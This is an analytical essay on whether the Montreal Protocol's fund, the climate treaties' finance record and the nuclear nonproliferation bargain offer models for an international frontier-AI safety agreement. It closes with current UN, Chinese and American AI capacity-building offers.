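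The trade rules penalized countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members. They later agreed to ban exports to non-members from 1 January 1993. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) also records plans to ban imports of products containing the chemicals. By then the 60 members accounted for over 90% of world production and consumption, so a non-member without its own factories would have had few suppliers left.

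In London in June 1990, members set up a Multilateral Fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered at least $9 million, or $15 million if other large users of the chemicals joined.

The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying with the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory in Egypt has to spend $800,000 on new equipment, $100,000 on a patent licence and $50,000 on retraining, and the new process saves it $150,000. With these invented figures, the fund would pay $800,000, which is the $950,000 total minus the saving. It would not pay for an extension the factory wanted anyway.

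Recipients had real control over this money. Seven developing and seven developed countries sat on the fund's executive committee. If they could not reach consensus, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so donors could not outvote recipients.

The London changes also tied poorer countries' obligations to the support richer countries provided. If a developing country received too little money or technology to comply, it could notify the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Other members then had to discuss the problem at their next meeting, and could not start non-compliance proceedings against the country until they had done so.

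A country will join an agreement only if it expects to be better off inside it than outside (the participation constraint). For poorer countries, the delay lowered the cost of joining, the trade rules made membership more valuable, and the fund provided money.

### Why did China and India wait?

By 1989, China had 12 CFC factories and India had four, and demand in both countries was growing fast. Both refused to join the ozone agreement unless rich countries paid the extra costs. Pfluger quotes a Chinese environmental official who accepted that ozone loss would hurt China's population more than any other, but called modernisation "so irresistible" that China would keep making CFCs. China's government proposed an international fund at a 1989 conference in London.

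India had more objections than China did. Two-thirds of Indian users of these chemicals were small or informal businesses, and the government did not know how to find them all. Officials also feared that India would depend on foreign substitutes it could not make itself. They wanted the technology as well as the money, but many Western manufacturers were reluctant to share it because of their patents.

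A developing country's delegate at the 1990 meeting also complained that rich countries could write laws to stop exports of ozone-damaging technology, yet claimed they could not guarantee the transfer of ozone-friendly technology. Governments that want access to AI would find this complaint familiar. The amended treaty required members to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on favourable terms, but it did not guarantee the transfer.

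India's delegate said the changes met many of her country's concerns, and China's delegate welcomed useful progress. Both promised to recommend the new text to their governments. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The timing suggests that money and technology persuaded both countries to join. They had stayed out of the 1987 treaty even though it already included the ten-year delay and the ban on imports from non-members. Pfluger also considers payments the main reason they joined, with the threat of trade sanctions second. But the London meeting that created the fund also extended the trade rules to more chemicals, and India joined only about six months before the export ban began, so the threat of losing trade may have mattered too.

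At least 20 developing countries, including Brazil, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria, joined before the fund existed. The delay and the trade rules were already in place, but help was only loosely promised. So many members probably didn't need the fund to join, although some may have joined early because they expected money to follow. The fund mattered most for the two countries that were large enough to undo everyone else's cuts and had refused to join without it.

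### What did the fund achieve?

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The protocol's Multilateral Fund had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries by June 2026, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That averages only about $127 million a year since 1991.

The money came slowly at first, but India stayed in the treaty. *The phase continues* (1995), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, complained that India had received just over $10 million of an expected $2 billion. The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for its first six years total $670 million for all developing countries, so it could not have paid India close to $2 billion by then.

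In Kigali in 2016, members agreed to use the same treaty to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many manufacturers had adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members met their first targets and that HFC use in developing countries has been falling since 2023. The fund has approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, or less than $2 million each on average.

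New contributions from donors have recently fallen by almost a third. In November 2026, members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. For 2024 to 2026, new contributions were set to total about $526 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*.

The treaty's technical experts had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.692 billion over the three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The new budget covers only 41 to 57% of that. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but many delegates said it did not reflect what countries need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The unspent $335 million suggests that something besides a shortage of money is also slowing projects down.

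### Kyoto and the Senate

One large donor told the London meeting that the ozone fund should not become a precedent for other negotiations. When governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in December 1997, they treated poorer countries very differently. Industrial countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, while developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

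The argument for exempting developing countries from Kyoto's emissions targets was that industrial countries had produced most past emissions, while poorer ones needed more energy to develop. The exemption also meant that joining required little of developing countries, and nearly all of them joined. But it led the United States, then the largest emitter, to withdraw its support.

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed new emission limits for industrial countries unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

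The US Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988, even though it gave developing countries a ten-year delay. Those countries still had a limit on their use of CFCs and would eventually have to make the same cuts. The Kyoto Protocol gave them neither a limit nor a date for one to begin. American companies could therefore expect Chinese competitors to avoid the same compliance costs for as long as the exemption lasted.

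Senators might still have rejected Kyoto if it had set targets for China and other developing countries with a ten-year delay, as the Montreal Protocol did. Burning less coal and oil would have cost the United States far more than replacing CFCs, and the Byrd-Hagel resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

### Self-chosen pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced Kyoto's division between countries with one duty for all of them. Its core, according to *Climate Contributions and the Paris Agreement*, is a commitment by all countries to submit a "nationally determined contribution", a plan for what they will do about climate change. Each country decides what to promise, and the agreement sets no penalty for missing an emissions target.

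| Agreement | Duties of poorer countries | Money | Cost of staying out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol | The same phase-out, ten years later | A fund for agreed extra costs | Loss of trade in the controlled chemicals |
| Kyoto Protocol | No emission targets | Mainly payments for projects that cut emissions | Loss of income from those projects |
| Paris Agreement | Pledges that they choose themselves | A shared goal without fixed national shares | No trade penalty |

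In *Balancing Equity and Effectiveness*, Carlarne (2019) considers the Paris Agreement a more effective model of cooperation, although the agreement provides no precise plan for reaching its goals. Participation is broad. By 18 November 2026, 167 members had submitted new plans, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that that month's climate summit in Türkiye failed to adopt. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026, even though members choose their own pledges.

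In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, says the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without international cooperation, compared with about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their current pledges. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway because renewable energy has become cheap, though government support helped lower its price. Warming of 2.6°C would still exceed the Paris Agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C.

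Carrying out those pledges depends partly on support from other countries. Climate Policy's *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (2019) counts 136 plans that depend on foreign finance, technology or capacity-building. The underlying study by Pauw, Castro and colleagues covered 168 plans, so about 81% were conditional to some degree.

Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, argue that support for poorer countries' climate plans could make the agreement fairer, but that so many conditions may make the plans harder to carry out. Many plans also define their conditions poorly, which makes it difficult to tell whether they have been met. Suppose a country promises to cut emissions by 10% alone and by 30% with support, then cuts them by 15%. If its plan never stated how much support it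 needed, donors can blame a lack of effort while the country blames a lack of money, and nobody can prove either wrong.

The ozone treaty avoided much of this problem because donors and recipients agreed on which costs the fund would pay. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own conditions, and no donor has to accept them. A government can also ask for more money than it needs, since it gains little by asking for less.

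### The $100 billion promise

The record of climate finance gives poorer countries some reason to attach conditions. In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They first reached that level in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure is about 30 times what the ozone fund has allocated in its whole history, so the amount of money cannot explain the ozone treaty's success.

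These totals include private investment that public money helped to attract, and mostly count commitments instead of payments. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) matched projects with payments from governments and development banks. It found that developed countries paid out $60.4 billion in 2024, about 59% of the official public finance total of $101.6 billion.

The other 41% may still be paid. A railway that a donor agrees to fund in 2024 could take ten years to build, so payments will lag behind commitments while commitments are growing. But a country cannot repair its flood defences this year with money that will arrive in 2030, and the donor can change its mind before then.

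Low-income countries received 7% of climate finance from developed economies in 2024, or about $9.6 billion, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. Most public climate finance also consists of loans, but the ozone fund can use grants to cover the extra costs of protecting the ozone layer, so factory owners do not have to go into debt.

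In 2024, governments set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, within a wider target of $1.3 trillion from all public and private sources. Thwaites (2026) points out in *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* that funding is still far from both. Funding would have to grow about 7.4% a year to rise from $136.7 billion in 2024 to $300 billion in 2035, but it grew only 2.9% between 2023 and 2024. The new goal is somewhat easier to reach because it counts a wider range of sources.

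Recent funding cuts make it harder to bring poorer countries into agreements. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that new public pledges fell by more than 70% in 2026. Pledges vary a lot from year to year because governments often announce several years of funding at once. But Rivera and colleagues found that 64% of the climate finance that governments gave directly in 2024 came from countries that have since cut their aid budgets or plan to. If AI powers offer money for joining a safety agreement, poorer governments will have good reason to ask when it will arrive.

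### Which conditions does AI share?

Pfluger doubted that other agreements could copy the ozone treaty, because its conditions were so unusual. AI shares some of those conditions. A few countries supply most of the chips and models that everyone else needs, much as the treaty's early members supplied most of the world's CFCs. Members of an AI agreement could therefore withhold something valuable from outsiders. A few other countries, such as India, have little AI capacity now, but their growth could eventually weaken an agreement that left them out.

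Replacing CFCs was much easier than making frontier AI safe. Engineers could find another chemical that cooled a refrigerator and estimate the cost of converting the factory. Nobody yet knows of a similar substitution that would make a powerful model safe. A fund could still estimate the cost of other safety measures, such as a testing laboratory or an incident-reporting office.

Compliance with the ozone treaty can also be checked without trusting governments, because scientists can measure the controlled gases in the atmosphere and compare the results with what countries report. They have found a discrepancy for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, and in November 2026 the treaty's members asked for more analysis of it. Training a dangerous AI model leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. Satellite images can help researchers estimate a data centre's capacity, as Cottier and Bye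 did at Horinger, but cannot show which model is running inside.

Historical responsibility is also less clear for AI. Rich countries had already damaged the ozone layer when they asked poorer ones to stop using CFCs. The most serious harms that governments fear from AI have not happened yet. Poorer countries can still argue that those who create the risk and earn the profits should pay for safety, but they cannot point to decades of damage.

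China's position would cause more trouble in an AI agreement than it did in the ozone treaty. Both the Montreal and Kyoto protocols treated China as a developing country, and the US Senate objected to exempting it from emission limits. Senators would probably object even more strongly if safety rules bound American AI companies but not Chinese ones. Governments could avoid this by giving lighter duties to countries with little compute instead of to poorer countries. The ozone treaty similarly limited its ten-year delay to developing countries that used only small amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals. A threshold based on total compute would put China with the United States and give Kenya and Bolivia lighter duties.

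Rich countries had also agreed to cut their own CFC use before they asked poorer ones to follow, and in London they agreed to end it by 2000. The United States and China have not accepted any binding limits on training frontier models, so other countries have no equivalent commitment to adopt ten years later.

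## What did the nuclear nonproliferation bargain achieve?

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised never to get any. These terms are much more unequal than those of the ozone treaty, which eventually required the same cuts from everyone. Nearly every country joined anyway, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

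Help with nuclear energy was part of the bargain, but it probably explains little of this record. Most members had no nuclear weapons to give up and did not want their neighbours to get any, and the superpowers pressured those that hesitated. Resentment has rarely led countries to leave the treaty, but it has led some to refuse stricter inspections.

### Who promised what?

The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. *The Nuclear Club* calls them "legacy members" of a club that closed on that date.

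The other members got two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires members that can help them develop it to do so. Article VI requires all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. Gibbons (2021) describes this wording as a watered-down response to countries that had wanted a real commitment to disarm. Article VI has no deadline, so a nuclear-weapon state can keep its arsenal for decades and still say it is willing to negotiate, while the other members' promise not to build a bomb gives them no such leeway.

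Until 1995, countries without nuclear weapons could press for disarmament by threatening to let the treaty lapse, because its initial term was only 25 years. Members had to decide that year whether to extend it. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the US delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of countries and made the treaty permanent without conditions.

The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That count includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. Apart from the five recognised powers, only North Korea, India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons.

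### How does inspection work?

Each member without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then compare the records with what they find, take samples, and install cameras and seals.

Much of this work resembles an audit. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89.6, they have to work out whether the missing 0.4 kilograms is measurement error or theft. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a gap this small is not alarming by itself. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. This is one reason inspectors at large plants also rely on cameras and seals.

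Auditing declared material does not reveal factories that a government has kept secret. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but it secretly acquired uranium enrichment technology during the 1980s. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. American intelligence had looked for the wrong signs. In 1983 the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme and expected any future one to depend on a reactor bought from abroad.

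The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must declare much more, from uranium mines to the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also visit undeclared sites at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary because NPT members had agreed only to the older inspections, and the IAEA cannot add to a country's duties without its consent. Amending the treaty would be very hard, since all five nuclear-weapon states would have to ratify the change, and even then the change would bind only the countries that accepted it. The IAEA therefore negotiates a separate protocol with each government. Roughly 140 countries, nearly three-quarters of the treaty's members, have one in force.

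*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the treaty nor the IAEA was designed or empowered to enforce the rules. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers each have a veto. Those five also decide which of their own civilian sites, if any, to open to inspectors.

### Did nuclear aid buy restraint?

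The nonproliferation bargain offered countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. The study used more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, material or know-how for peaceful purposes. The pattern held even for training scientists, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

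In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow ran a similar test on aid from the IAEA itself. Miller reports their finding that countries that received help with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The agency also supports uses such as medicine and farming, but its help with the fuel cycle may have made it easier for some countries to build the weapons its inspectors look for.

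Neither finding proves that aid caused weapons programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with reactors. Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a separate study of the agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers used nuclear aid to strengthen their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and many such countries had dangerous neighbours.

Suppose 20 countries face a serious threat and 80 do not. A quarter of the threatened countries seek a bomb whether or not anyone helps them, and none of the safe countries do. If suppliers help 16 of the threatened countries and 20 of the safe ones, 4 of the 36 recipients will seek a bomb (11%), compared with 1 of the other 64 (under 2%). Aid looks dangerous in this invented example, although it has no effect. Fuhrmann accounted for security threats, but a leader's private fears and ambitions are hard to measure.

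*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to Fuhrmann. Kroenig's research focuses on a narrower kind of aid: enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If most of the danger comes from that kind of aid, a country could train hospital physicists abroad without much risk.

Miller studied reactors rather than agreements. The two measures are quite different, since more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power but never begun to build a power reactor. Miller's main comparison covers each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, while the success rates below cover weapons programmes from 1954 onwards.

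| Measure | Without nuclear energy | With nuclear energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only working reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

The 0.51% represents only about four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years. One of the four was Iran's, which began while work on the country's reactor was suspended. Once Miller accounted for wealth and industry, countries with energy programmes had 1.4 times the odds of seeking a bomb, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having an industrial base multiplied the odds by more than seven. Weapons programmes are so rare that Miller's tests could have missed a modest effect, as he acknowledges.

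Miller suggests that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Foreign intelligence agencies watch reactors closely, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel for the most common type of reactor. North Korea and Israel avoided much of this scrutiny by building secret reactors without an energy programme.

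These studies give little support to the idea that nuclear aid persuaded countries not to seek nuclear weapons. Aid that a supplier can inspect and cut off may at least have limited the harm. A country keeps its trained physicists whatever it does next, but it can lose its fuel deliveries, much as foreign users lost access to Anthropic's models in June.

### Why did almost everyone join?

Most governments gave up very little by joining. Bolivia had no bomb programme to abandon, and it gained if Brazil and Argentina abandoned theirs. In the participation constraint, *c* was close to zero and *b* was positive, so most countries needed no extra incentive to join. The difficult cases were the few dozen countries that could have built a bomb and might have wanted to.

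Kaplow (2022) argues in *Signing Away the Bomb* that even these countries joined mainly because they expected the treaty to work. The book uses records from Australia and Switzerland, along with membership data, to show that countries were more likely to join when many others had already joined, inspections were strong and others had kept their word. A country that might need a bomb wants to know that its rivals won't get one. Stricter inspections can therefore attract members, although many scholars expect demanding treaties to deter them.

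The same reasoning applies after countries join. Kaplow finds that the more violations members have seen, the more likely they are to cheat. Japan's repeated internal debates about nuclear weapons are the book's main example.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) give more credit to the superpowers. In their model, the United States and the Soviet Union had to work together to coerce some countries, which was feasible only because most others complied willingly.

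An invented example shows why both parts matter. Suppose the superpowers have the resources to coerce only ten of 180 countries. If 170 comply willingly, the superpowers can coerce the rest. If 20 refuse, ten of them will escape coercion, and some of the other 160 may reconsider. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found.

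Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' collusion to the trouble each had with an ally that had built its own bomb. France pursued an independent policy within NATO, and China broke with the Soviet Union. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, whose review appears in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, thinks they neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the growing balance between the superpowers' arsenals.

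Kaplow's explanation is hard to separate from the one based on pressure. If American threats brought in ten countries and another 20 then joined because membership had grown, all 30 could appear in the statistics as evidence of confidence in the treaty. H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024) discusses a book by Gibbons that puts American leadership at the centre, and one reviewer thought even this book understated American coercion. Pressure probably mattered most for the countries closest to a bomb, and confidence for the rest.

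Much of this confidence would be missing from an agreement on frontier AI. Egypt gains from Saudi Arabia's promise not to build a bomb, but a promise by Tanzania not to train a frontier model would do almost nothing for Kenya. Countries with little AI capacity need restraint from the AI powers, and restraint by the nuclear powers was the part of the NPT bargain that was least fulfilled.

### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

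India took part in negotiating the treaty but refused to sign it. China had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and the treaty's 1967 cut-off let China keep its weapons while denying them to India. In 1998, Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, called this "nuclear apartheid". Resentment of this unequal treatment and fear of China both gave India reason to refuse, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

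In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for sales. From 1992, members would sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. India would not open its military nuclear facilities, so it could buy very little.

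In September 2008, the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors, accept a version of the Additional Protocol and continue its halt on nuclear tests. India could then buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons.

The exemption brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also made treaty membership less valuable. India kept the bomb and still got much the same access to the nuclear market as countries, such as Brazil, that had given it up. In the participation constraint, this lowers *a*, the value of what outsiders lose. No country left the treaty in response, so the damage to membership was small. Pakistan wanted a similar exemption and did not get one, though China kept selling it reactors.

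An AI agreement could face the same problem if a country with growing capacity, such as India or Saudi Arabia, held out for better terms. Granting those terms might well make everyone safer in the short term, but countries that had joined early would learn that they should have waited.

### Refusing new duties

Some governments have refused the Additional Protocol because the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy said the country would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazil may have other reasons too, since it wants to protect its enrichment technology and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Egypt also refuses and has long complained that Israel remains outside the treaty.

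Suppliers could make the protocol a condition of sale, but they compete for customers. Gibbons notes that Egypt refused the protocol but still arranged Russian and Chinese help for its reactor at El Dabaa, and finds little evidence that either supplier demanded the strictest inspections. If American and Chinese companies compete to supply the same ministries with AI, safety conditions could weaken in the same way.

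It is unclear whether faster disarmament would have changed any country's mind. Scheinman (2021) considers the historical evidence that disarmament slows the spread of nuclear weapons largely inconclusive. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, yet Brazil and Egypt still refuse the protocol. About 140 countries accepted it even though none of the five powers had disarmed. Resentment seems to matter most when a country also has a practical reason to refuse.

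Frustration with Article VI also produced a rival treaty. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. Perera (2026) reports in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* that 101 states support the treaty and that its first review conference made nine decisions by consensus. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined, which makes consensus easier to reach but means the treaty has not eliminated any warheads.

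### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review how well it is working. Their latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed to agree on one.

The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed text. The immediate cause was one sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet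 of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that NPT review conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks on disarmament.

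The inequality between members affected the draft's content more than whether it passed. The five powers disagreed about a great deal, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations, negotiators dropped calls for a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, for a halt to producing bomb material, and for promises not to use nuclear weapons first. They also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, an issue Pakistan raised again at the Security Council in November.

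Many countries without nuclear weapons disliked the result but seemed prepared to accept it. Ireland, also speaking for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said many of them had shown considerable flexibility and had expected more from the nuclear powers. They did win one argument, when a large majority kept support for the nuclear test ban in the draft over American objections. Viet said other sections had difficulties too, so the document might have failed even without the sentence on Iran.

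The treaty remains in force, and members plan to hold the next review in 2031. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other states would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep their own. If Kaplow is right, though, members will watch one another's conduct more closely than the nuclear powers' disarmament. In that case, the treaty would be in more danger if Iran or Saudi Arabia acquired a nuclear weapon than if another review conference failed.

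### Can inspectors count chips and models?

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need something its inspectors could count. Bomb material suits inspection fairly well because it is physical, scarce and hard to make. Chips have some of these features, but model weights have almost none.

| | Bomb material | AI chips | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What an inspector can count | Kilograms | Individual chips | Known copies only |
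| Making more | Needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant | Needs one of a few advanced factories | Copying takes a computer and some storage |
| After a theft | Some is missing | Some are missing | The original is still there |
| What having it reveals | Often a possible route to a bomb | Little about its use | Some abilities, after testing |

The audit at the plutonium plant works because any material removed is missing from the plant's stock. If an employee copies an AI model's weights, however, the company still has the originals and its records still balance. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could still check how well a company protects its weights, but they could not confirm how many copies exist.

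Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. An inspector inside a data centre could count them exactly, instead of estimating their number from satellite images as Cottier and Bye did at Horinger. But a count would not show what the chips were doing, since the same ones can train a dangerous model or answer questions for a hospital. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs is roughly fixed by physics, but better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so any limit based on the number of chips would have to fall over time.

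Nuclear inspections can also miss secret programmes. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest skills could build the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and that most countries that developed them on their own did so undetected. A hidden data centre large enough for frontier training would probably be easier to find than a centrifuge plant, because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat.

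The IAEA is a poor precedent in another respect, because its inspectors mainly check countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries that already have advanced AI, above all the United States and China. A closer precedent is New START, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear bases. It expired in February 2026, and the two countries have not replaced it.

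## Could money and access to AI be exchanged for safety commitments?

The UN, China and the United States all offer developing countries help with AI, but none of their main offers requires a safety commitment in return. Researchers have proposed more explicit exchanges, in which a country would receive compute, models or money if it accepted certain safety duties. Such an exchange could suit a country with large data centres, provided the country trusts donors to deliver the help and donors can stop it if the country breaks its promises.

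### What is on offer?

The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. An advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the fund in 2024, along with a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The General Assembly has created the panel and the dialogue but not the fund, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it still had no funding in September.

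Three billion dollars is about two-thirds of what the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has ever allocated, but AI hardware is expensive. If an advanced chip cost $40,000 to buy and install (an invented figure), $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips, slightly fewer than the estimated equivalent at Huawei's Horinger campus. Even a tenth of that, 7,500 chips, would transform research in Africa. Researchers and developers in all 54 African countries have fewer than 1,000 graphics processors available to them, according to a UN envoy cited by Mills.

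The UN's capacity-building network has made more progress. Guterres announced in Shanghai in July that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to it, according to IPS's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). A contribution could be anything from a few training places to a data centre, so the number of countries is weak evidence of how much help will follow.

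China's main offer is the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and others.

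Eight more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed two weeks later, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That would bring the total to 37, but by 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported. Either one more country had signed by then or the earlier count of 29 left out China.

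WAICO is not yet running. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, according to the news agency Xinhua. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported.

The agreement's stated aims include AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But the first priority listed in Yicai's report on WAICO's plans is international cooperation on capacity-building through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and the third is to support the UN's role. According to the report, membership will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

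One part of the American offer is Pax Silica, a group for securing supplies of chips and minerals that began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including Chile, Kazakhstan and Panama, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories by Tanner and colleagues' count. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives a membership of 35, but that is the number of governments that signed a separate summit text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership.

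The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes plans to expand access to compute, invest in data centres and jointly export AI technology. Its main commitment on regulation is to support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". The partnership therefore links access to AI with lighter regulation, the reverse of exchanging access for safety commitments. A signatory could still require companies to report incidents and describe its rules as pro-innovation, but it would receive no extra benefit for doing so.

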